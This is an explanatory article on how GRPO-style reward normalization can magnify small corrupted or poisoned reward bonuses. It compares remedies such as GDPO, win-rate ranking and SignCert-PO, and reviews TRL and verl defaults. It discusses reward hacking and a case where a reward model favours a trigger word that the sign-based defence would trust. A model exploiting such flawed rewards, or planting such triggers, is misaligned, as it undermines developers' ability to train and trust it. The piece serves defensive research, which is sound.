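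Li and colleagues report consistent improvements over GSPO on mathematics, summarizing long texts, and labeling tool calls. Their method was also more robust in controlled tests with contaminated rewards. The full method also changes how the update weights whole responses, so the improvements on ordinary tasks can't be attributed to the bounded scores alone.

The bound does almost nothing against a small bonus in a tied group. In the group with scores of 0.70 and 0.71, the distances are far below κ, so the map leaves them practically unchanged. With the median as the center and no floor, the response with 0.71 gets an advantage of 2.83 and the others get 0, so the gap is 2.83 instead of 3.02. Only $s_{\min}$ helps, because it works like a floor under σ. With $s_{\min}$ = 0.1, the advantage falls to 0.10.

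Shared offsets still cancel because the robust center moves by the same amount as the scores, but changes of scale no longer cancel exactly because κ and $s_{\min}$ stay fixed.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO is for training with several rewards. Standard GRPO adds them up and then normalizes the sum, whereas GDPO normalizes each one within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

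GDPO then normalizes the result over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. It aims to keep distinctions that standard GRPO loses. For example, in a group of two responses scored on two right-or-wrong rewards, standard GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2. GDPO gives the better response twice the advantage when it wins on both rewards as when it wins on only one.

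Over five runs of the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.81% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO. It followed the format in 80.66% of its outputs with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. On AIME, with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, a model of the same size scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

But GDPO can make a small corrupted reward more influential. If one component adds δ for carriers and nothing for other responses, its normalized values don't depend on δ, and its push is $w\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. With two carriers in eight and a weight of 1, this is 0.43. Standard GRPO produces a push that large only in tied groups. In mixed groups, a bonus of 0.05 would produce a push of about 0.02 under standard GRPO, but still 0.43 under GDPO.

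The weight gives better control because GDPO applies it after normalizing. In a tied group, standard GRPO cancels the weight on a shaping term, but with GDPO a weight of 0.05 reduces the push to 0.02. This limit holds however large the corrupted component becomes. The weight helps only if the corruption affects a separate reward that the developer already trusts less. If a poisoned reward model provides the only reward, GDPO normalizes its scores just as standard GRPO does, apart from the final scaling over the batch.

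Even a correctly applied weight may not have the intended effect. In the paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. The researchers attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

Giving the length reward only to right answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it increased the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition also removes reward differences due to length from groups where every answer is wrong, but not from groups where every answer is right. It can't be applied to a hidden bonus inside a reward model's score.

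### Ranking the responses

Pref-GRPO, which rewards a picture for the share of other pictures it beats, reduced visible drift in image models. Ranking also prevents one huge score from dominating, but it discards the size of every difference, so a tiny bonus can make a picture win every comparison with otherwise equal pictures.

Suppose all $G$ responses are equally good, $k$ of them are carriers, and the judge always prefers a carrier to a non-carrier. Each carrier beats the $G-k$ other responses and, on average, half of the remaining carriers. Each other response beats only half of its fellow non-carriers. The gap between their average win rates is

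$$\frac{(G-k)+\frac{k-1}{2}-\frac{G-k-1}{2}}{G-1} = \frac{G}{2(G-1)}$$

In a group of eight, this gap is 0.57 however many responses carry the bonus, as long as the bonus is large enough to decide the comparison. With a bonus of 0.01, mean-only normalization of the original scores would give a gap of 0.01, so ranking magnifies that bonus 57 times before any division by σ. A floor under σ would help little, because win rates are widely spread even when the responses are equally good.

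Random errors by the judge don't solve this. If the judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the gap shrinks by only a fifth, to 0.46.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts would preserve the size of the difference. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, a bonus of 0.01 gives a gap of only about 0.003, as long as the training program doesn't then divide by σ.

### Is the sign of the advantage reliable?

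In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use information from inside the reward model. They assume that much of the harm from a flawed reward model comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make a bad response more likely instead of less. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how little the reward model would have to change for an advantage to switch sign.

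Many reward models end in a linear layer that multiplies a list of features $h$ by weights $w$. For response $j$, the smallest change to $w$ that flips the sign of the mean-only advantage has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group. The method multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, with $\epsilon$ set to a chosen quantile of the $\Delta_j$ in the batch. Reliable advantages stay almost unchanged, and fragile ones shrink. If $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$, the factor is negative and the update for that response reverses.

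Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions, with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. They used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. In most settings, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than Dr. GRPO and three other defenses, one of which uses several reward models. SignCert-PO needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data. The experiments covered errors of ordinary reward models, with no deliberate poisoning.

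Whether the method would catch a small bonus depends on the features. Since $A_j = w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta_j = \|w\|\,|\cos\varphi_j|$$

where $\varphi_j$ is the angle between $w$ and the response's difference from the average. The size of the score difference alone doesn't matter. If the responses differ in many ways but their scores are nearly equal, the cosine is small and the method treats the advantages as fragile. That is the usual situation in a near-tied group, so SignCert-PO should weaken many small corrupted differences. But if the responses are almost identical except for a trigger word that the reward model has learned to favor, the cosine can be large, and the method would trust the bonus.

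SignCert-PO starts from Dr. GRPO, which already omits the division by the group's standard deviation. Its results therefore show what the reweighting adds to mean-only normalization, but they don't show how well it would counter magnification under standard GRPO.

### The remedies on the same batch

The table compares the rules that depend only on the scores, using the earlier batch of 32 prompts. In that batch, 20 groups are tied and 12 are evenly split, and each group of eight has two carriers. Each figure is the push toward the corrupted feature divided by the push toward right answers. The figures are calculations, not experimental results.

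| Rule | Bonus 0.01 | Bonus 0.05 | Bonus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.45 | 1.48 | 2.66 |
| Mean-only or batch-level | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Floor of 0.3 under σ | 0.03 | 0.14 | 2.66 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| GDPO, weight of 0.05 on the bonus | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Win rates, then division by σ | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.55 |

The GDPO rows assume that the bonus is a separate reward, and the last row counts a tie as half a win. For small bonuses, a floor works almost as well as leaving out the division. When the bonus is as large as the reward for a right answer, only the small weight in GDPO keeps the feature from dominating.

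### What the software does by default

By default, the GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library samples eight responses per prompt and divides by each group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, it adds them before normalizing. A developer who adds a small shaping term and changes nothing else therefore gets the full magnification in groups where the other rewards are tied.

A developer can change the normalization rule with one setting. `scale_rewards` accepts "batch" for batch-level scaling and "none" for mean-only normalization, and `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` selects GDPO's approach. A developer would have to write a floor under σ or a filter for near-tied groups, because the documented settings include neither. These settings come from documentation that lists version 1.6.0 as the latest stable release. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists version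 1.10.0, so users of newer versions may need to check the settings again.

The trainer also logs the fraction of samples from groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation, but even a tiny bonus takes a tied group out of that count. The logged overall standard deviation covers the full batch, so it doesn't show how close the scores are within each group. To spot magnification, developers need to log the distribution of σ across groups, ideally next to the σ of the main reward alone.

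The verl documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes rewards normalized relative to the group. By default, verl samples one response per prompt, so users have to raise that number to give GRPO responses to compare.
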